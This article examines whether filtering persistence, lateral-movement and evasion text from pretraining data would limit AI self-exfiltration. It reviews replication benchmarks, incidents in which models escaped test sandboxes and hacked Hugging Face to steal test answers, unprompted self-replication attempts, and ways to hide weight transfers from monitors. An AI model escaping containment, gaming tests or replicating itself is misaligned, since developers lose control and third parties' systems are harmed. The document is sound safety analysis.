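# Filtering persistence and evasion techniques from pretraining data to limit AI self-exfiltration

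## The proposal and the argument behind it

Filtering offensive-security text out of pretraining data is a proposed safety measure for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Offensive-security text is writing or code about how to attack computers. The argument is that an AI agent trained without it would be less skilled at copying itself to machines its developer does not control, if it ever tried to. Defenders use the same material in their daily work, so filtering it out would also make the model less useful to them.

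### How a model acquires its skills

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce errors in the model's output, and the abilities the model gains are stored in them. The weights are saved as files, and anyone with those files and enough suitable hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further.

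Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Much of the data comes from the open internet, which contains a lot of material about breaking into computers. In post-training, developers then show the model worked examples of a task, or let it attempt tasks and reward the outputs that succeed. A program can check the outputs when the task is writing code. Since January 2025, according to the same survey, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computation when the model is run. This is a problem for filtering only pretraining data, because the model may learn a skill through practice that it never read about.

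Developers filter data before training by running a keyword list or a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) over the text they have collected and removing what it flags. In unlearning, developers train a finished model further until it no longer shows some chosen knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that current unlearning algorithms can be fragile and can have unintended effects on other capabilities.

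Filtering is attractive by comparison because the weights never held the knowledge, so there should be nothing to recover. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) makes a strong version of this argument, claiming that a model cannot generate information absent from its pretraining unless post-training or supplied context provides it. That is hard to dispute for facts, such as the details of a particular break-in, but a model may be able to assemble a skill from related knowledge that the filter left in. Much of the disagreement over the proposal is about how much of hacking is fact and how much is skill.

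### Self-exfiltration and the attacker's skills

An AI system self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights to a computer its developer does not control. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in the post *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* that whether a model can do this is the key question for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues objectives its developer did not intend.

Leike reasoned that a developer controls a model as long as it can take the model down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. Leike suggested that, for the near future, this roughly means as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers. A model running there can still do harm, but the developer can stop it after noticing the harm. Once the model runs on someone else's server, the developer has to ask the server's owner to intervene. The owner may not answer, and by then there may be backups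 that nobody can find. Leike thought self-exfiltration was likely impossible to reverse.

Autonomous replication is a wider term, covering any case in which an AI agent sets up working copies of itself or another model without human help. Leike treated it as a later stage, relevant only after the weights have got out or the developer has released them. Leike also expected it to be easier, because far more people could do it than could get a model out of a well-secured lab. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-replication among the possible causes. It is less settled whether AI systems can replicate. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control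 from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed two studies of models from before mid-2025, which had conflicting findings.

The names for the skills come from computer security. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a catalogue called ATT&CK that sorts attackers' techniques by the attacker's goal. One such goal is persistence, which means keeping access to a system through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. Lateral movement is going from one compromised computer to others on the same network. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that attackers often pass through several systems and accounts to reach the one they want. Detection evasion is avoiding the notice of security software and staff. MITRE now files most of this under "Stealth" and lists techniques for breaking the security tools themselves separately.

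An AI agent trying to exfiltrate itself could use lateral movement because its weights may be stored on a different machine from the one it works on. It could use evasion because copying very large files tends to attract attention, and persistence because a copy that cannot survive a clean-up is soon gone. But these three make up only part of a break-in. MITRE lists fifteen attacker goals, with separate entries for getting into a network, stealing passwords and taking data out.

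### Ben Moshe's case for leaving the text out

Shay Ben Moshe, who has a background in cybersecurity, made the proposal in a short post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*. Ben Moshe urges developers to keep knowledge that enables cyberattacks or biological weapons out of frontier models (the most capable of their day). All the examples in the post come from cybersecurity.

Ben Moshe's list of material to remove includes records of specific known vulnerabilities, ways of exploiting them, hacking tools, the capabilities of antivirus software and the protections built into operating systems. He considered two further categories more debatable: the source code of commonly attacked software and technical accounts of real incidents. Most of this material concerns breaking into a machine. The list doesn't name persistence or lateral movement, though accounts of real incidents would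 cover both. A filter aimed at persistence, lateral movement and evasion is therefore narrower than the original idea, and it differs in focusing on what an attacker does after getting in.

Ben Moshe thought such a filter could work because the material is fairly narrow and self-contained, so a model trained without it would lose little elsewhere. Ben Moshe also thought a classifier built from a small language model could easily detect the material. The filter could work even if the classifier missed a moderate amount, because models at the time needed many examples to learn anything. That reason weakens as models learn from fewer examples.

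Ben Moshe also expected little resistance, because most legitimate uses of a language model don't need offensive knowledge. Developers would have no strong incentive to include it, and worry about lawsuits or reputation might push them to drop it. Some customers would still want it, such as militaries and penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They could train narrow models, which carry less misalignment risk than general ones. (A commenter objected that a model without security knowledge would write insecure code.) Ben Moshe hoped that careful developers would adopt the practice voluntarily, that others would follow once standard tools existed, and that governments could use it as a simple first case for regulating training data.

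Ben Moshe claimed that filtering would delay the danger from misaligned models. A model that had never read about hacking would have to learn the techniques as it worked, for instance from the internet, or invent them without knowing what defences people had built. Ben Moshe expected models to gain both abilities later than they would otherwise become dangerous. Safety researchers could use the extra time, perhaps with help from powerful models.

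This is a prediction about the order in which abilities arrive, and such predictions go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that web browsers are now among an AI agent's ordinary tools, so what an agent can learn from a page it has just opened already matters. In the post, Ben Moshe disclaims any direct relevance to the alignment problem and any significant reduction in risk from superintelligence. When a commenter worried about an AI clever enough to learn hacking from scratch, Ben Moshe agreed that anyone writing on the subject should stress that limit.

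*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (May 2023) makes a related proposal. It recommends leaving out documents about a model's own internal workings and about methods for detecting and neutralising misaligned AI. It predicts large safety gains with almost no loss of general capability. The subject matter differs from Ben Moshe's, but both proposals assume that a dangerous model needs some knowledge that a useful model doesn't.

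### The five premises

For self-exfiltration in particular, the argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. An AI agent needs these attack skills to replicate outside its developer's control.
2. Developers can separate the text that teaches the skills from the rest of the training data.
3. Removing the text removes the skill, and the skill stays removed.
4. The skill does not arrive by another route, such as post-training, a web page or the model's own reasoning.
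5. The gain in safety outweighs the loss to people who defend computer systems.

A model might not need attack skills to escape. Leike named three ways for a model to get out, and only one involves exploiting flaws in the developer's computer systems. In the other two, the model persuades or tricks an employee into copying the weights. A model trained on no text about lateral movement could still attempt either of these. Leike also imagined an escaped model that runs a business, possibly a criminal one, and pays for its own cloud computing. Such a model would have less need for persistence techniques than one that had broken into the computers it runs on.

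Removing the skill is also in tension with limiting the harm to defenders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. If that holds for computer security, a filter for persistence, lateral movement and evasion alone may be too narrow to work well, and something closer to Ben Moshe's long list would do better. But the long list would also remove much more material that defenders use. The premises can therefore each seem plausible even if no single filter satisfies them all.

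None of the five concerns what a model is inclined to do. The survey gives three conditions for loss of control: an AI system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and its setting gives it the access and opportunity to do so. Filtering acts on the first. Developers who cannot be sure of a model's goals might want filtering as one of several layers of protection against self-exfiltration, though they would have little need for it if they could be sure.

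### When the model is the threat

Most published discussion of filtering concerns misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. In an experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data because people might misuse a model that could supply it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places training data filtering under the safety of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and covers loss of control under a separate heading.

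In self-exfiltration, the model itself takes the harmful action and its developer tries to stop it. Events in July 2026 made this easier to imagine. OpenAI was running internal cyber tests on models whose guardrails it had removed, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) recounts that the models broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nobody had told them to do this. Anthropic then checked its records and found that several Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed environments and into three organisations' systems. The newsletter reports no copying of weights, so these were not cases of self-exfiltration. The motive also doesn't have to be sinister. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, said in Fortune (2026)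 that the OpenAI incident showed no sign of scheming or of an attempt to mislead users.

A model can also escape its developer's control without copying its weights outside the company. Robert Wiblin (2026), describing a report by the evaluation group METR on how four large AI companies use their unreleased models, wrote that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small "rogue deployments" inside those companies, pursuing goals the company may not share. Skill at evading detection would matter in these deployments too.

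The two threats partly overlap. Leike pointed out that someone inside or outside a lab could instruct a model to exfiltrate itself, and Uuk and colleagues note that autonomous replication is relevant to misuse as well as to loss of control. For judging a filter, the relevant difference between the threats is who can change the model.

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain the model. The Center for AI Safety notes that malicious users can alter open-weight models to bypass safeguards and gain access to dual-use capabilities, which have both harmful and ordinary uses. The demanding test of a filter against misuse is therefore tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to restore what the filter removed. If a modest amount of training on attack manuals restores the skill, the filter does little to stop someone who has the manuals and can rent a few chips.

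A model inside a lab usually has no such option. It has only the skills it learned in training and whatever it can read while it works. Tamper resistance is therefore weak evidence about whether a filter limits self-exfiltration, and a filter that is too easy to undo for an open release might still be worth using on a closed model. It matters more whether the filtered model still fails at an attack when it has a browser and technical documentation, and whether the skill returns when the developer gives it ordinary training in programming and running computer systems. A low score on a written test of security knowledge is not enough to answer either question, because an agent that cannot recall a technique may still be able to look it up or work it out.

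Most of this argument does not apply to open-weight models. As Leike observed, releasing them already exfiltrates them, so a filter can at most hinder what they do next, and only until someone retrains them. Developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A closed model with permission to start training runs could in principle teach itself or its successor what the filter removed, so tamper resistance matters for that model too.

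## What replication requires and how well current agents do it

The first premise is that an AI agent needs attack skills to replicate outside its developer's control. Some parts of replication do involve attacking something, but others, such as installing software on a new machine, are routine system administration. Since 2025, several groups have tested agents on the separate parts and on the whole sequence, and their results suggest which parts hold agents back.

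### The four abilities in RepliBench

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the most systematic attempt to list what replication requires. It adapts fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work back to everything that has to go wrong for it to happen. Here the accident is an AI agent spreading copies of itself across the internet, which takes four abilities. The agent has to obtain its own weights, obtain resources (the money or computing power to run copies), set up a working copy on a new machine, and persist there, which means keeping its access and staying out of human control for a long time.

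AISI split these four domains into 20 task families containing 86 tasks. One resource family requires the agent to open an account with Amazon's cloud-computing service, and another requires it to fool an identity check with a forged ID and a matching photograph. For weights, the agent must move a model's files to another server past security measures of varying strength. The recursive replication family requires it to deploy a copy of itself that can deploy the next copy. One persistence family involves building a system to direct a network of machines. AISI ran all the tasks in a sealed environment and simulated outside services, such as payment processors, where possible.

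The tests covered seven leading models of the time. A task counted as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeded. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest version of 9 of them. Models were good at obtaining computing power. They navigated cloud providers' websites, picked suitably sized machines and handled cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to send money, but they failed the identity check completely. They could not reliably get weights out past realistic defences. They were also weak at setting up copies and at persisting, especially at deploying an agent from scratch so that it would keep running.

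Those results are now out of date. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that, in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, success on self-replication tests was over 60%, up from under 5% two years before. AISI acknowledged that the gains had come only in controlled, simplified environments. It still thought models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to gain access to new computing resources and keep it. The report's RepliBench results date from the third quarter of 2025, before the release of any model that has since done well at the whole sequence.

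AISI designed RepliBench to identify models that probably cannot replicate because they cannot do all of its tasks. A model that can do each task might still fail to complete them in sequence, so as models pass more of the tasks, the benchmark becomes less informative and tests of the full sequence become more informative.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, published such a test in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one machine to work from. An isolated network connected it to a second machine, the target, which ran a web application with a flaw the researchers had planted. A single prompt told the agent to break in, find login details and set up a working copy of a model on the target, along with its harness (the software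 that lets a model run commands and see the results). The agent then worked without human help. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

The Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases for anyone to download, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and could not access their own weights, so the researchers had them copy those of the largest Qwen model in the test, about 119 gigabytes of files. Claude's results are therefore evidence that it can autonomously replicate another model, but not that it could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

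The table gives results for the first target and excludes runs in which the model refused. Some models refused often (the largest Qwen refused 77 times in 124), but refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers framed the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without refusal | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 36 (100%) | 2 (6%) |
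| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 | 37 (100%) | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 9 (36%) | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 25 (81%) | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 28 (58%) | 16 (33%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 12 of 36 runs (33%). Its predecessor GPT-5 logged into the target in 45 of 47 runs but never got a copy working.

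The Claude models had no difficulty breaking in. Opus 4 took full control of the target every time but still almost always failed to replicate. Opus 4.6, nine months later, did better only at transferring the files, installing the software and getting the copied model to respond. Across the seven models in the table, 60 runs failed before the agent controlled the target and 134 failed afterwards. Many of the later failures had mundane causes, such as transfers timing out or the agent running out of room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

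The Qwen models are a partial exception. Qwen3.6-27B, the most successful of them, failed at the break-in in 20 runs and at a later step in 12, so a filter that made it worse at breaking in could have caused more runs to fail.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell to 9% at the second target and 6% at the third. Each target had a different kind of flaw. In a separate demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human involvement after the first prompt. The copy in India was working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

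All the targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw and none of the protections a company would normally have, such as intrusion detection. Each application also stored login details for the underlying machine, which real web applications rarely do. Air and colleagues point out that an attacker would typically need additional lateral movement to get that far. The agents also knew the target's address in advance, whereas an agent on the open internet would have to find a vulnerable server with graphics processors powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, identified the pace of improvement as the new finding. That seems right, because the success rates rose while the targets stayed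 the same.

An experiment with easy targets also doesn't prove that models can only manage easy ones, as OpenAI's account of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach shows.

The models in Palisade's table are no longer the strongest available, and developers have less reason than before to publish new figures. Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues note that the 2026 version removes this trigger, and that OpenAI has moved autonomous replication into a research category that no longer delays releases.

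### Small models on cheap devices

Anthropic's researchers have published an experiment on the stage of replication that follows a break-in. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small open-weight models could spread across cheap household electronics, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Nobody could shut down such a population from one place, but it would grow slowly, taking days to double.

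The researchers first tested installation on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of device they tried. The devices included a small hobbyist circuit board and a PC with a gaming graphics card, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Notes written by earlier copies raised small models' success rate at installation from 45% to as much as 84%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). For this step, then, a model can make up for much of what it doesn't know by trial and error.

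Zhou and Freeman also split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens per second, or one short word or word fragment every two and a half seconds. The researchers did the splitting themselves, so the result shows that the hardware can run the model but not that an agent could set this up unaided. It does suggest that a population of copies running on such devices would be weak. The Chinese article gives their estimate that a network of 2 million hijacked devices, the peak size of a real criminal network called Kimwolf, could run about 133,000 copies with a combined output equal to that of 40 high-end data-centre chips.

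The experiment closest to full replication used eight cloud machines imitating Android devices behind a firewall. The researchers placed a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, on one of the machines and had an AI model direct it. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself over and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

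Zhou and Freeman also describe how they simplified the test, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Every imitation device had an open port that required no login, so they regard the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the worm from a separate server. It instead installed a different model on them, with 8 billion parameters.

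Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment contained no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He noted that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, and that the researchers told the programs to spread and deliberately left the machines open. Even under those conditions, in his view, the experiment did not show what its headline claimed. The Dispute Index records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology site The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

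Kurtzer's objection about self-replication is strong, because the installed copies were of a weaker model, and models of that size could not yet run the full cycle. If someone had switched off the server running GLM-5.2, the spread would presumably have stopped. It matters less here that the researchers told the programs to spread, since they were testing whether a model could replicate, not whether it would try. The absence of hacking weakens the warning about smart ovens but makes the experiment more useful for judging a filter. Even with the break-in removed, no small model in the test could complete the rest of the cycle, and knowledge of attacks would not have helped them do so.

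### Which steps draw on security knowledge

Most of the steps in these experiments come in two versions, one that involves defeating somebody's defences and one that doesn't.

| Step | When it takes security knowledge | When it is ordinary administration or commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights | The agent must get past access controls and monitoring | The agent may already read the files, or downloads an open-weight model |
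| Getting a machine | The agent breaks into someone else's | The agent rents one, or already manages one |
| Starting the copy | Rarely | The agent transfers files, installs software and fits the model to the hardware |
| Staying there | Someone is looking for the copy and trying to remove it | The copy has to restart after a crash, and somebody has to pay the bill |
| Spreading further | The agent moves through a network without permission | The agent rents more machines or uses others it manages |

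Starting the copy is the clearest example of ordinary work, and people do it every day when they run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Most of Palisade's runs ended at this step. The Chinese news site's article on Anthropic's study also says that setting up a model on an unfamiliar machine was the real obstacle for an automated program, and that security benchmarks had already shown models could find targets and break into them. A developer could not remove knowledge of how to set up a model without making the model much worse at programming.

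Some obstacles to replication are unrelated to offensive security. Models failed RepliBench's identity check because they couldn't forge a convincing ID, which requires fraud and image-making skills. AISI expected them to get better at this as image generation improved, and filtering out offensive-security text would not affect that.

Staying on a machine is the hardest step to classify, because persistence includes making a program start again when the computer restarts, which anyone running a website also needs to do. Only attackers try to do it without the owner noticing and after the owner has tried to clean up. An agent that had never read about malware would still know how to keep a service running, but it might not know what a defender would check.

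Persistence, lateral movement and evasion, which the filter targets, played almost no part in the successful runs. Palisade's agents found login details, so they didn't need lateral movement. No security software was monitoring them, so they had nothing to evade, and nobody tried to remove the copies, so they didn't need persistence. Anthropic's imitation devices were even less protected. A model with no knowledge of the three techniques might well have scored about the same in both studies. These results don't show that the techniques are unnecessary outside the laboratory, because the researchers had removed the conditions in which an agent would need them. The models of early 2025 struggled when AISI tested them in conditions closer to those, with defences around the weights and a requirement to keep access to a machine.

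### When the agent has to break in

An agent that has no machine to copy itself to and no money to rent one has to break into someone else's. The first premise is most plausible for this agent, because its skill at installing software is useless if it cannot break in.

How much a filter would slow it down depends on more than its success rate. A population of copies grows if the average copy makes more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. With *a* attempts per hour, a chance *p* that an attempt succeeds and an average life of *L* hours, the condition is

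*a* × *p* × *L* > 1.

A filter that covered how to get into computers would lower *p*. One that covered only persistence and evasion would mainly shorten *L*.

In Palisade's tests, a replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and the largest Qwen model succeeded in 6% of its runs against the third target. At one attempt an hour, a copy would have to last roughly 17 hours to replace itself. If a filter cut the success rate tenfold, to 0.6%, the copy would have to last about a week. That is still less than the median of 10 days that organisations take to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. Even a large loss of skill might therefore not stop an agent from spreading across easy targets that nobody watches closely, where it would also need little skill at evasion.

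The calculation favours the agent because it assumes an endless supply of easy targets with the right processors. Such servers are still a small fraction of those on the internet. Once the agent had used up the easy ones, it would face better defences, so it would be less likely to get in and its failed attempts would attract attention. The three techniques would then start to matter, and a filter could plausibly determine whether the population grows or dies out. A filter would therefore help most against an agent trying to spread through well-defended networks, and rather little against one running on neglected machines.

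Anthropic's household-device scenario is an extreme version of the second kind. Most owners of a TV box would never check it for intruders, so a copy of the agent could last for months without any skill at hiding. The agent would still need to find a way into the device, and Zhou and Freeman did not test whether it could.

### When the agent already has access

Many agents don't need to break into a system to replicate. A company may give a coding agent permission to manage its servers, and a person who downloads an open-weight model may run it as an agent with a cloud account and a budget. If such an agent can read a set of weights and start programs on another machine, every step of replication can be an ordinary administrative task.

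Agents could do this early on. Air and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, replicated itself in 70% of trials when it had direct access to the target. In Palisade's own test, Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 29 of the 35 runs (83%) in which it had gained full control. A filter that removed all offensive knowledge would have left the 83% figure roughly unchanged.

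In tests, agents have also used such access to try to replicate without being instructed to. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, and over half of the models tried to replicate themselves. But AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to the end of 2025, so this behaviour seems to depend heavily on the situation.

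A frontier model inside its developer's company is somewhere between the two cases. It may have wide permissions on the machines where it works but none on the ones that store its weights, in which case it has to break into them against defenders who expect the attempt. If it has permission to read the weights, it can copy them without an attack, but it still has to get them out of the company's network, and their size makes that harder. Nolan notes that some frontier models may have upwards of 5 trillion parameters. At roughly one byte per parameter, as in Palisade's Qwen files, that would come to about 5 terabytes, some forty times what the agents in the experiment moved. Few computers outside a data centre could run a model that large.

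Detection evasion would help a model exfiltrate itself, and it is the only one of the three skills that a filter might usefully weaken. The benefit depends on the developer watching for large transfers. Air and colleagues warn that AI companies routinely move large models, so a theft can look like normal work. A model that knows its employer's habits may be able to hide a transfer among the others without having read anything about how attackers do it. Limiting which agents can read the weights, and where those agents can send files, would obstruct the copying regardless of what the model had learned in training.

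## Separating offensive-security text from the rest of a corpus

The second premise is that developers can find text that teaches attack skills and remove it without losing much else. A pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents or more, so software has to do the sorting. Researchers have described several such filters in detail, but those filters targeted biology, weapons or medicine, not cybersecurity. Others have built classifiers that find cybersecurity text, but in order to train models on it rather than remove it. Together, these filters and classifiers give a fair idea of how well software can sort text by subject, but they are weaker evidence on whether it can tell writing for attackers from writing for defenders.

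### How the published filters work

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to train models that know little about biological threats. Their filter has two stages because matching words takes almost no compute, while running a neural network over every document takes a lot.

The first stage is a list of 6,178 technical terms, which the researchers used a language model to draw up from about 15,000 papers that experts had identified as relevant to biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. The second stage is a classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, that scores the remaining documents. The filter drops those that score above a cut-off. The expert-labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite many of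 them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the subject in other forms. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the language model itself.

The strong version of the filter left out the classifier and dropped every document the list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or roughly 35 million. The most lenient version used the classifier with a high cut-off and dropped 0.94%. Both versions had the same target, so the amount of text a filter removes depends heavily on how much of the target text its makers are willing to let through.

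In their experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of finding weapons text. The method that used the least compute matched a list of names, and the one that used the most had a large language model judge each document against written rules. They compared most of the methods by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are targets) and recall (the share of all targets that the method flags).

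F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1, and one with low precision or low recall scores badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, and a much smaller model that the researchers trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. They used the small model because running Claude over the whole corpus would have cost too much.

Both scores come from synthetic documents, which language models wrote by answering either questions about weapons or ordinary science questions. The ranking changed on real data, where the small model alone filtered better than the small model with Claude as a second check on what it had flagged. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm is too nuanced to define in a simple prompt. A cybersecurity classifier with a similar score would need the same test on real text before anyone relied on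 it.

### Removing documents or removing tokens

Both of these filters keep or drop whole documents, even when only one paragraph of a long report is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead classified each token (a word or word fragment) separately. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous, while keeping related knowledge of biology.

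Researchers have tried two ways of filtering flagged tokens. In the first, the token stays in the text as context for later tokens, but the model isn't trained to predict it. In the second, a blank placeholder replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

Labels for single tokens are hard to obtain. Rathi and Radford made theirs with a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe in words. They chose 600 medical features and marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens, so that the marks covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only its last word. Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels. It reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing.

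The token classifier scored an F1 of 0.894 on web documents, compared with 0.941 for a classifier of whole documents. But removing tokens suppressed medical knowledge as much as removing documents did, and it reduced biology knowledge less. One likely reason is that models learn from short passages in documents that are mainly about other subjects. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from short passages in English text. A document filter must either leave such passages in or remove the whole document.

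Dangerous documents also contain harmless text. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, gave hazard scores to individual sentences in a collection of papers chosen for their hazardous biology. At the cut-off that worked best in their main test, 40.5% of the sentences counted as hazardous. At other cut-offs they tried, the share was 25% and 86%. They used the scores to mark sentences, not to delete them, but filtering by passage would also require choosing a cut-off.

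Token-level filtering of cybersecurity text could in principle remove a passage on how an intruder hid and keep the advice on repairing the damage, but only if the two are in different sentences.

### Accuracy when the target is rare

When the target is rare, most of the text that even an accurate filter removes can be harmless. In an invented example, a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 0.2% are targets, and a filter catches 95% of the targets but wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

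| | Targets | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 200,000 | 99,800,000 |
| Removed | 190,000 | 998,000 |
| Left in | 10,000 | 98,802,000 |

Only about 16% of the documents the filter removes are targets, and its F1 on this corpus is 0.27. On a test set with equal numbers of targets and harmless documents, the same filter would have an F1 of 0.97, slightly better than Anthropic's best classifier. An F1 score therefore means little unless the proportion of targets in the test set is also known.

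The result depends most on the assumption that the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, which may be too high. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier for cybersecurity text over FineWeb, a public collection of about 24.5 billion web documents. It flagged 0.51% of them, so it cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 0.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, about 28% of the documents the example filter removes would be targets. At a rate of 0.1%, 66% would be.

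An average rate also doesn't show where the mistakes fall. They cluster around the filter's target, so they can affect a model more than losing a random 1% of the web, which would hardly matter. O'Brien and colleagues looked at a small sample of what their filter had removed and concluded that its false-positive rate was probably high. The sample included an article on oil prices that mentioned a new coronavirus variant and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. A cybersecurity filter would more likely wrongly remove text about running servers and protecting networks, because it shares so much vocabulary with offensive-security text.

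The 10,000 targets left in the corpus may matter too, though Ben Moshe expected filtering to work despite a moderate number of misses. Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by flipping some of its labels at random. When errors were few, even a small increase made the filter significantly less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by flagging far more text and training a larger model, but the heavier filtering lowered performance in all areas. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

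### Classifiers that recognise cybersecurity text

Ben Moshe expected offensive-security text to be easy to detect, and software can recognise cybersecurity as a subject. The RedSage classifier, a small model from the same family as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, had 93.8% precision and 90.2% recall on a set of web articles. Its training examples came from Reddit, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and a repository of scientific papers. Forum categories and tags supplied the labels, so nobody had to read millions of posts to label them.

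Cisco built a similar pipeline for its own security model. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), the pipeline selected text first with a list of about 800 terms and then with a classifier, which scored an F1 of 0.924, well above the list alone. In a later count of cybersecurity content in other datasets, the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) found that a few keywords produced many false positives because they also had meanings outside computing.

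None of these classifiers separates offensive from defensive security text. Cisco had a language model label 26,000 documents as related or unrelated to cybersecurity. *Primus* (2025), another collection of security text, used writing from security sources as positive examples and ordinary web pages as negative ones. A manual for intruders and a manual for defenders would both count as positive.

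The sources that Suryanto and colleagues picked by hand show how mixed the subject is, since they include MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, hacking tutorials and the manual pages for standard Unix commands. About a quarter of the text is material that the researchers labelled as offensive skills, and more than half is documentation for command-line tools.

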